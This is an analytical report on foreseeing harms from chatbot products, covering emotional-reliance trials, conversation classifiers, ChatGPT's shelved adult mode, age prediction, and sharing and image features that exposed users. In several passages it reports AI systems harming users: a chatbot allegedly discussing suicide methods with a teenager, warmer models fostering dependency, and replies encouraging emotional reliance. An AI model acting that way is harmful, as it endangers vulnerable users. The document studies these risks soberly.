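People who used the voices that had worried OpenAI did slightly better than people who used text. But the largest difference, 0.11, is small whether the unit is scale points or standard deviations. In every group, most people never became very dependent. The average dependence score after the first week was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale.

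People assigned personal conversation topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (0.03), but slightly less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06).

### What the researchers randomised

Random assignment makes groups alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the assignment or from chance. Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. The last column of the table therefore shows only a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may talk to the chatbot more.

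The data give some support to both explanations. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Heavier users' social contact also fell more during the month (−0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation). Fang and colleagues still found a link between heavy use and less socialising after adjusting for how sociable people were at the start. That counts against the simplest version of the second explanation, but a break-up during the month, for example, could still have both increased someone's use and reduced their socialising.

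Even the voice results are not purely randomised, because they are adjusted for how long people talked. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text, and the voice itself probably caused much of the difference. The adjusted results therefore leave out any harm the voice did by keeping people talking. A company deciding whether to launch a voice needs to know its total effect, including the effect of the extra minutes. The *New York Times* concluded that voice mode "didn't make a difference", which is a reasonable reading of effects this small.

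The trial had other weaknesses:

- It had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample, but holidays or the season could explain this.
- The first measurement of dependence came after a week of use, so the adjusted results may miss any attachment that formed in the first few days.
- More than 60% of recruits did not finish, and they may have differed from those who did.

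From the study, the safety researchers got the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions. According to the *New York Times*, they weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The colleagues' doubts about the evidence on heavy use were reasonable. But a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so it needed much less evidence than a change that was harder to make or undo. OpenAI could also have tested the reminder itself by random assignment.

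### Classifying conversations without reading them

To analyze real use, Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Each classifier is a language model that answers a narrow question, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers first check for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use or dependence. Twenty more specific classifiers run only if a related broad one finds something, which saves a lot of computation. No person read the conversations. The system kept only the labels, linked to an internal user number so the researchers could follow people over time.

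They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", people who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of advanced voice mode on at least one day. Even most power users rarely triggered the classifiers, but the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this group almost completely.

The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a survey. Among about 400 power users who answered it and had enough conversations in English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real, although people who answer a pop-up survey may not be typical.

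In everyday use, voice conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations. In the trial, where people could not choose between voice and text, voice did not clearly produce more emotional conversations, and text often produced more. The difference in everyday use probably arose because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak. Without the trial, an analyst might well have attributed that difference to voice itself.

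Long conversations can inflate such counts. In the trial, a conversation counted as emotional if a classifier flagged any message in it. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000, a conversation of 200 messages has an 18% chance of a false flag, so heavy users will look more emotional than they are. When studying real-world use, the researchers reduced this problem by running the classifiers on whole conversations.

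Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 had a broader subject, which Sharma and colleagues call disempowerment. It covers conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement, or lead to actions that don't reflect the user's values. Their method has four stages:

1. A small model discards conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user shows malicious intent.
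2. A larger model rates the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment, and for related conditions such as attachment and dependency.
3. The same model writes a short description of the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group without quoting anyone word for word.

The researchers see the counts and the group summaries but not the conversations. The first stage removes malicious users, so most of the remaining potential harm is accidental.

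In Anthropic's summary of the results, about 1 in 1,200 conversations showed severe attachment and 1 in 2,500 showed severe reliance or dependency. A user in the severe attachment category might say, "I don't know who I am without you". Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

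The study also adds to the doubts about thumbs-up ratings. Users gave lower ratings than average when they appeared to have acted on Claude's advice or drafts in ways that went against their own values. But users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations favourably. Ratings may therefore help identify some actions that users regret, such as sending a message to a former partner, but not cases where users act on a delusion.

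Sharma and colleagues checked the larger model against human raters and found that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of theirs. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the right answer for all but the severe ones, which matter most here.

Anthropic's method also counts conversations instead of people. OpenAI's user numbers count people, but to produce them the company has to keep a record of each person's emotional state.

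### OpenAI's estimates of weekly prevalence

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress or attachment. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, using the figure of 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite.

| What the conversations show | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
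|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so they total fewer than 3 million people. The share of messages for suicide uses a wider definition that includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the rates stayed the same, the first row would represent at least 700,000 people and each of the others at least 1.5 million.

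OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance is stricter than the wording of its estimate. The definition covers exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The estimate counts people who may have "heightened levels of emotional attachment", some of whom may be fond of a chatbot without neglecting other parts of their lives.

OpenAI called these figures its best current estimates and warned that they could change materially. Because these conditions are so rare, even a low error rate in the classifier can greatly distort the estimates. Suppose that 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the classifier catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. The estimate would be 0.07%, and more than 40% of flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false alarms but did not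 say how many.

The announcement also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the model's replies were desirable. This figure does not measure how accurately anyone can identify a user in distress. It may also be only slightly higher than chance, since two clinicians who each approved four in five replies at random would agree 68% of the time.

OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had made replies that fell short of the company's guidelines 65% less common in conversations about severe mental illness or suicide, and about 80% less common in those involving emotional reliance. Clinicians comparing the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found smaller reductions, between 39% and 52%.

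These gains may not last. Replies that encouraged emotional reliance became more than twice as common with the later GPT-5.4 in the replay study by Williams and colleagues, though that study used a different measure. OpenAI's decision to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models may therefore matter more than any single improvement.

### Why prevalence does not show cause

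The estimate of 560,000 people does not show whether ChatGPT caused their psychosis or mania, made it worse, or had no effect. Some people develop psychosis whether or not they use a chatbot, and many of them will be among ChatGPT's 800 million users. Some probably find it easier to describe their fears to ChatGPT than to a doctor.

Comparing the rate with that of the general population wouldn't show whether ChatGPT is causing harm. People in a severe episode may stop using ChatGPT, or use it only for things like recipes, so the rate could be low even if the harm is real. A falling rate could mean that distressed users have recovered or that they have stopped using ChatGPT.

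To find out whether chatbots cause distress, researchers would need to randomly assign people to use one or go without, then follow both groups. A developer usually wants to know only whether a new voice, memory feature or personality makes things worse, which a long enough A/B test can show. In both cases, researchers should ask people directly about their sleep, friendships and health, because a classifier can't assess someone who has stopped talking to the chatbot.

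Phang and colleagues believe that experiments on users' emotional well-being require informed consent. This is surely right, but the people in most danger may be the least likely to volunteer. The voice-mode trial could measure small changes in ordinary people, but it was too small to reveal much about rare, severe cases. If a problem affects 0.15% of people, a trial of 981 would include only one or two of them.

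### Newer trials

One trial did include a group without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, among 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and that four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is somewhat reassuring about moderate use, but a simple comparison of two groups this small would reliably detect only a fairly large effect, of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

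The strongest evidence on the effects of chatbot design comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of an open model to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version every weekday for four weeks.

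The estimated average difference in emotional health between people who used the warmer versions and those who used the colder ones was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. But the warmer versions increased attachment. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and people were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. People also found the warmer versions more engaging, though this advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. An A/B test lasting a day or two would have measured the initial appeal but not its decline.

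Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. They estimated one additional case for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one. These cases were identified from questionnaire answers, which fall far short of a diagnosis, but the same rate would involve many people at ChatGPT's scale. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level.

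Giving the model access to earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. This result is mildly reassuring about memory features for the general population, but not for people having a psychotic episode.

People who discussed emotional subjects with the AI for a month had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations), but no worse than a separate group who had talked to it only once. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take time from something more useful rather than do direct harm, but they did not randomly assign people between the one-off group and the month-long trial.

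Even a short conversation may change where people turn for support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, had people discuss a recent emotional experience for five minutes with an AI or another participant. Afterwards, 70.1% of those assigned to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a person. The alternative was a stranger, so the result doesn't mean that people would choose an AI over a friend. But the researchers also analysed preferences in the 28-day ChatGPT trial and found that personal conversations had shifted them towards AI and away from humans. These conversations had slightly lowered scores for emotional dependence, so a dependence questionnaire can miss a gradual change in habits.

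All these experiments lasted a month or less. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year, a more realistic period for this kind of harm. It linked sustained companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. However, users chose how much to talk to the chatbots, and only 439 of the original 1,182 completed the second survey, so the study can't establish that companionship was the cause.

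### Safeguards introduced in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI began to address risks that emerge gradually. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specialised model writes about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations, for example to treat an ordinary-looking question with more care if the user talked about suicide the day before. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says it uses them only for serious safety concerns.

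The summaries supply some of the feedback missing in the earlier hazard analysis of a memory feature, where a classifier judged each conversation separately. But they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would miss a user who returns every evening to the same delusion without mentioning violence or self-harm.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to be difficult. Within a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests measured ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show whether fewer people came to harm.

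MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released that September, extends such testing to everyday problems. More than 80 mental health experts helped develop it, and people outside the company can use it. But *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that independent tests of that product by Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes another safeguard, which lets an adult nominate a friend or relative as a trusted contact. The nominee has to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then aim to review the case within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message without any details of the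 chat.

The human review should reduce false alarms, and the feature encourages the human contact that emotional reliance can displace. But it helps only people who enrol in advance and have somebody to nominate, which may exclude the most isolated users. OpenAI's announcement reports no measured effect. The company could measure this by inviting randomly chosen users to enrol first, then asking both them and those not yet invited, with their consent, how often they had turned to someone they trust when in distress.

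## ChatGPT's adult mode, shelved before launch

OpenAI's planned "adult mode" would have let adults have erotic text conversations with ChatGPT, which refuses to write explicit sexual content. The company announced it in October 2025, delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 without having released it. Advisers and staff had warned that it could lead to emotional reliance and that minors would get access. The order of events leaves it uncertain whether this foresight prevented a harmful launch.

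### From the announcement to the hold

OpenAI had already written in May 2024 that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such material "in age-appropriate contexts", Michigan Public (2024) reported. But in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, still cited the lack of a "sex bot avatar" as an example of growth the company had turned down, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*.

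In a post on 14 October 2025, Altman announced erotica for verified adults, with a launch planned for December. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that the post surprised staff and caused particular frustration because OpenAI had introduced a council of outside well-being experts just hours earlier.

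OpenAI then moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January, the council unanimously opposed the feature, but OpenAI had already told council members it would go ahead. In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying in a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* that it would "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". On 25 March, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had put the feature on hold indefinitely.

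The project was still active in September 2026, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica. The project had no launch date, and there has been no sign of a launch since.

### The case for launching

Altman mainly argued that OpenAI should treat adults as adults. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, he compares the policy to film ratings, which keep some films from children without banning them for everyone. Erotic writing is legal for adults in many countries, and a company that refuses to produce it restricts hundreds of millions of people to protect a much smaller number.

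If ChatGPT refuses adult requests, some people will also turn to services with weaker safeguards. Fortune (2025) cites an estimate by Ark Invest that adult-focused AI platforms had taken 14.5% of a market that OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier. However, an adult mode in a product as popular as ChatGPT would probably attract people who would never have looked for one of those services.

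The film comparison works well for a single erotic story, but less well for a chatbot that replies, adapts to the user and is available every night. Amanda Askell, who works on ethical questions at Anthropic, similarly said after the announcement that AI romance was more worrying than AI erotica because it could make users vulnerable to the company.

This suggests a narrower product that writes erotic fiction but doesn't play the user's lover. OpenAI's plan partly matched this, since the company intended to allow only text and said it was training its models to discourage exclusive attachments.

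### The advisers' threat model

The council originally had eight members, with expertise in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising the company, asking questions and helping to define healthy use of AI. They had no power to block a launch, and OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

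NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases* gives a fuller summary of the *Wall Street Journal* report. The council's warnings, combined with risks that OpenAI employees had listed in internal documents, amount to a threat model:

1. An adult begins having erotic conversations with ChatGPT.
2. The user becomes emotionally attached to it.
3. The conversations become compulsive, and perhaps more extreme.
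4. The chatbot displaces partners and friends.
5. In a crisis, the user turns to the chatbot, which makes things worse.

One council member described the last step as the risk of creating a "sexy suicide coach". The reports don't specify which adults the council was most worried about, but lonely people and those already attached to ChatGPT seem most likely to follow this path. The council also expected minors to get around any age check, which would expose them to sexual content and the same risk of attachment.

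The member who gave this warning cited ChatGPT users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot. By late March, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. In the best-known case, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him more than 200 times. OpenAI blamed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", among other things.

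These cases make the fifth step plausible, but they are allegations, and none involved adult mode. The second step has less support, because trials have found that a warmer chatbot increases attachment but did not isolate the effect of erotic conversation. The council had identified a plausible way serious harm could occur but had not established how often it would.

The council usefully looked beyond whether the feature worked, but it had weaknesses as a way to foresee harm. OpenAI chose the members, and *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* noted that none was an expert in suicide prevention. Eight people who agree after a discussion also provide less evidence than eight who reach the same view separately. Before the announcement, OpenAI could have asked each member to estimate the likelihood of each step and say what evidence would change that estimate.

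The council's independence has also become less clear. Sara Johansen, one of the original members, now heads OpenAI's product policy on mental health and well-being, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). Her appointment brings expertise closer to product decisions, but an employee is in a weaker position than an outsider to criticise them.

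### What the age-prediction errors mean

OpenAI's age-prediction system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as account age, the times of day the user is active, and the age the user gave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT applies the teenage protections when the estimate is uncertain. An adult can remove them by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside verification company.

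At one stage of testing, the system reportedly classified about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI estimated internally that it had roughly 100 million under-18 users a week. At that rate, the system would treat about 12 million minors a week as adults.

That figure is not a forecast of how many minors would have had erotic conversations. If one in twenty had tried the feature, the number would be 600,000. Both figures assume that the test result applied to all minors and that OpenAI had not improved the system before launch. The estimate of 100 million is also uncertain, because OpenAI can't always tell which users are minors.

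But minors who look for erotica are probably not typical. They may be more likely to give a false age or to use ChatGPT late at night, and both could mislead the system. Its error rate for these minors could be well above 12%.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach to adult mode as relying on age prediction instead of strict identity checks. But The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that ChatGPT's app code referred to planned age verification for the feature. If every user had to show identification before turning on the feature, errors in age prediction would matter much less.

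The Next Web also gives a different error rate, about 10%, which it interprets as one in ten users. If the rate refers to minors classed as adults, the number misclassified falls to 10 million. If it refers to all users, it is a poor measure of how often the system misses minors. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million, so minors made up about 11% of them. A system that labelled everyone an adult would therefore miss every minor with an error rate of only 11%.

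Both error rates could be correct. An error rate of 10% among 900 million people means 90 million errors. These could be 12 million minors classed as adults and 78 million adults (just under 10% of all adults) classed as minors.

OpenAI can miss fewer minors by accepting more misclassified adults, or the reverse. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the share of minors it misses from 12% to 6% but raises the share of adults it misclassifies from 5% to 10%. That setting would protect 6 million more minors and place another 40 million adults under teenage restrictions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults have already complained about such mistakes, partly because correcting them means handing over more personal information.

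Errors can also add up over time because predictions can change, as OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains. If the system mistakes the same 12% of minors for adults every month, the total stays at 12 million. If each month's prediction is independent, 78% of minors would pass as adults at least once in a year (1 − 0.88¹²). The true figure would probably be between 12% and 78%.

OpenAI responded to the 12% figure by saying its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Both points may be true, but neither shows that the system was good enough for this feature. An error rate acceptable for filtering gory images may be too high for controlling access to erotic role play.

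OpenAI put age prediction into use anyway. Since August 2026, it has helped decide who gets ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, says this version covers every user under 18 whom OpenAI can detect. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked how well the company detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age. The hold on adult mode makes missing a teenager less harmful, because a teenager classed as an adult still can't get explicit content from ChatGPT as easily as adult mode would have allowed.

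### Why OpenAI stopped

The advisers' warnings alone did not persuade OpenAI to shelve the feature. The company was still planning to release it after January, and when it postponed the launch in early March, it said publicly that other work mattered more. By the end of March, it had put the project on hold indefinitely.

OpenAI may have shelved adult mode for several reasons. Investors questioned why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and some employees doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that investor criticism and internal resistance were decisive.

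Before OpenAI fired her in January, Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, told colleagues that she opposed adult mode, according to Futurism. OpenAI said that it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether her objection contributed to her firing.

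The engineers also had trouble making the feature safe. They had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content, and when they used training data that included it, the new models sometimes wrote about bestiality and incest. OpenAI struggled to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of sexual violence and child abuse. These problems were separate from the risk of emotional reliance, and they gave the company a strong reason to delay regardless of the council's advice.

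OpenAI's commercial priorities were also changing, and in the same period it closed its video app Sora and scaled back its shopping feature. Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that the hold looked first like "a pure business decision", at a time when OpenAI would not want to worry potential investors. Jessica Ji of CSET pointed instead to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health.

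These explanations overlap. Investors were worried about OpenAI's reputation partly because of the harms that advisers and critics had predicted, and OpenAI had listed the lawsuits over users' deaths among the main risks to its business. So the predictions probably influenced the decision indirectly, by making the feature look like a bad investment. This is a fragile safeguard, because the same warnings might not have stopped adult mode if it had promised much larger profits.

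The case is therefore good evidence that people can foresee such harm, but weaker evidence that a company will act on the forecast. People could foresee the problems without inside information. Within days of the announcement, the businessman Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep minors out and said nobody yet knew how addictive language models could be. OpenAI could have asked its council and measured its age-prediction errors before promising a launch date.

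OpenAI never released adult mode, so nobody can check whether it would have caused the predicted harm. For this reason, the OECD classes it as a hazard rather than an incident in *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'*. A collection limited to incidents would omit cases like this one and understate how often companies stop a risky launch.

### The research OpenAI says it needs

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision. This is a sensible response to the weakest part of the council's threat model. But waiting will help only if somebody does the right study, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a study design or said what result would justify a launch.

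One option is to recruit consenting adults who have proved their age, give a randomly chosen half of them the feature six months before the others, and compare how dependent the two groups become.

The trial would need about 52,000 people in each group to detect a rise in heightened emotional attachment from 0.15% of users in a given week, OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, to 0.225%. OpenAI could probably recruit that many, but even a trial of that size would be too small to measure an effect on suicide. The company would still have to decide how much risk of rare deaths to accept for a feature that most adults might use without harm.

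## Sharing and image features withdrawn within days

The warnings about adult mode concerned what ChatGPT would say to people. An AI product can also do harm through a button or a default setting, even when the model works well. OpenAI withdrew such a feature in July 2025, and Meta and Google each withdrew one in July 2026.

### ChatGPT's "discoverable" chats

ChatGPT users can share a conversation by creating a link to a copy of it. In 2025, OpenAI added an option that let search engines list the copy. According to *You Might Have Sent Your ChatGPT Conversations to Google* (2025), the user clicked "share", chose to create a link, and passed a notice saying that their name, custom instructions and later messages would stay private.

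*The ChatGPT sharing dialog* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the window containing the option. The window was titled "Public link created" and had an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with "Allows it to be shown in web searches" in smaller text.

Willison thinks the confusion was reasonable, though some commentators couldn't see how anyone had misunderstood this. "Discoverable" is jargon. To understand the smaller line, users had to know already that a link can be impossible to guess and still open for anyone who has it, and that "web searches" meant public search engines such as Google, not a search within ChatGPT. Many people also click through any box that gets in their way.

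Willison's best point is that hardly anyone who shares a chat with a friend also wants it to appear in Google. A sensible user could therefore conclude that the box must mean something else. The earlier notice about privacy probably didn't help. OpenAI left out the user's name, but people often identify themselves in what they type.

Before launch, OpenAI needed to ask what a hurried user would assume the checkbox did. It could have asked some people to send a chat to a friend, then asked those who ticked the box which people they thought could now read the chat. If a quarter of them were wrong, ten interviews would have had a 94% chance of including at least one person who was wrong.

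OpenAI at first called the labelling "sufficiently clear", according to Morris (2025) in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*. On 31 July, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company was removing the option because it created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to".

### How many chats became public

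Fast Company broke the story in *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations*. It found nearly 4,500 chats through a simple Google search and said the count was probably incomplete. Some of the chats described addiction, abuse or serious mental health problems. A researcher then collected a much larger set, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*.

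Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues found 102,683 links to shared ChatGPT conversations in search engines and web archives in August 2025 (*Chatbot Confessions*, 2026). They used a language model to check 87,035 of these conversations and found private data in 6,135, or 7%. That figure is approximate because the model's results matched human experts' judgments on only 77.5% of a sample of 200 conversations from ChatGPT and two other chatbots.

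In the longest conversations, 60% of the private details came in the last quarter. Someone who glanced only at the top of a long chat before sharing it could easily have missed them. Mollaeefar and colleagues recommend that companies scan a chat for private data before the user shares it. This seems a better safeguard than a clearer label.

They sorted the disclosures using LINDDUN, a privacy threat-modelling method. One of its seven threat types, "unawareness", covers users who don't know what is happening to their data. LINDDUN would have led OpenAI's team fairly directly to the problem with the box, unlike a security exercise that begins with an attacker.

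These figures are not counts of mistakes. Some people surely wanted their chats to be public, and many of the chats were harmless. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many people ticked the box by accident.

### Why removing the option did not undo the exposure

After removing the option, OpenAI worked to get the chats out of search results, and nearly 50,000 disappeared from Google. But Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reported that 110,000 complete conversations remained in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. In one, a user in an Arabic-speaking country asked for a story attacking the president, and the details could have identified the user.

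OpenAI could have reduced this exposure. The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, said it would probably have honoured a request from OpenAI to exclude the shared chats, but the company had not made one. Exclusion would not have recovered copies others had already taken. Journalists downloaded 93,268 chats from the archive for The Washington Post's *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for*, published in November 2025.

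Digital Digging attributes the archive's saved copies to the "share" button, so the archive may include pages shared by users who left the search box unticked. Removing the box did not fix this, because the link itself was public.

OpenAI's current help page, *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, says the company does not intend search engines to list shared chats. But anyone with the link to a chat shared from a personal account can open it, and users can't set an expiry date or limit the link to named people. On business accounts, only members of the same workspace can open a shared chat. OpenAI could offer a similar restriction to all users, but recipients would then have to sign in.

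The company should have asked what it could not undo. Publishing a page on the open web is almost entirely irreversible, since anyone can copy the page within minutes.

### The Meta AI feed and later leaks

In June 2025, some users of Meta's chatbot app posted private conversations to a public feed, apparently without realising it. The app offered two ways to share. Willison's screenshot shows one was "Post to feed", with the note "anyone can see it and engage". The other created a link for "specific people".

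Willison considers this wording excellent but the design worse than ChatGPT's. With millions of users, some will press a button without reading the text, however clear it is. The case suggests that a company shouldn't rely on a label alone when the mistake is so serious, though it doesn't prove that clear labels failed in June. Willison took the screenshot in August and notes that Meta may have improved the wording by then.

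The feed appeared on the app's home page, so strangers could immediately see a personal question posted there. Meta would have found this risk by asking who would see a post, and could then have kept public posting out of the menu people used to send a chat to a friend.

Other companies had similar trouble even after OpenAI's widely reported withdrawal. Within weeks, Google had listed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026, shared Claude chats appeared in Google results, some reportedly containing names, addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*). Claude chats had also appeared in Google results the year before.

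Anthropic replied that it gives search engines no list of shared chats, that nobody can guess the links, and that users choose to make the content public. This fairly describes how the links work, but it doesn't address what users expect. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) points out that most people who share something they made with Claude probably don't expect strangers to find it through Google. By 2026, this harm was easy for companies to foresee because it had already happened with several chatbots.

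### Instagram photos in Meta's image generator

Meta released an image generator called Muse Image on 7 July 2026. One feature let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a new picture, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). The tool used the account's public photos as a reference.

Meta let Muse Image use photos from every public Instagram account by default. To opt out, people had to find a setting or make their account private, and Meta did not notify them when somebody used their photos. iGeeksBlog's *Meta’s new Muse Image AI can use your Instagram photos* notes that opting out didn't delete pictures users had already made.

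Meta withdrew the feature on Friday 10 July after users, privacy advocates and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected, but it kept the rest of Muse Image. In the Associated Press article *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*, Veiga (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had wanted to give people control over how their public content was used, but that the feature had "missed the mark". Meta did not say which objection had persuaded it.

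The problem was the consent of the people in the photos, who might never have opened the tool. A user could be delighted with a picture that its subject knew nothing about, so an A/B test of user satisfaction would have missed the problem. The lack of notification made this worse, because people can't complain about a picture they have never seen.

Meta defended the feature by saying it followed Instagram's existing policy on reusing content, according to tbreak's *Meta’s Muse Image lets people tag your Instagram in AI prompts*. The feature also excluded private accounts. The law firm CMS notes in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) that the technology was not particularly new. Anyone could already save a public photo and upload it to another image generator.

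That makes the added harm smaller than some critics implied, but doesn't remove it. Tagging takes less effort than finding and uploading photos, and a button in Meta's own app makes it look as if the person has agreed. Someone who made an account public years ago to show holiday photos agreed to let strangers see those photos, not to let strangers put them in invented scenes.

If nobody changed a setting, the tool could use the photos of every adult with a public account. Meta must have known this, since it had a written policy that people would not receive notifications. Its staff had probably thought to ask before launch whose photos the tool could use by default, but somebody also needed to treat the answer as a reason to delay the launch.

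### Invented landmarks in Google Earth

On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth, its service for viewing satellite pictures. The company suggested using it to "bring history to life" or give a favourite place a makeover, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google Earth removes artificial intelligence image generation feature*.

Henk van Ess, an online researcher who had compiled the list of archived ChatGPT chats for *The Washington Post*, used Google Earth's AI feature to add a nuclear reactor to a satellite image. *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature* (Combs, 2026) shows the result. Other researchers warned that convincing fakes would damage public trust and make fact-checking harder (The Straits Times, *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash*, 2026).

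Google withdrew the feature in less than a day. In a statement quoted in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026), the company acknowledged that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world". It had seen users share screenshots that appeared to break its rules, and it planned to restore the feature with stronger safeguards.

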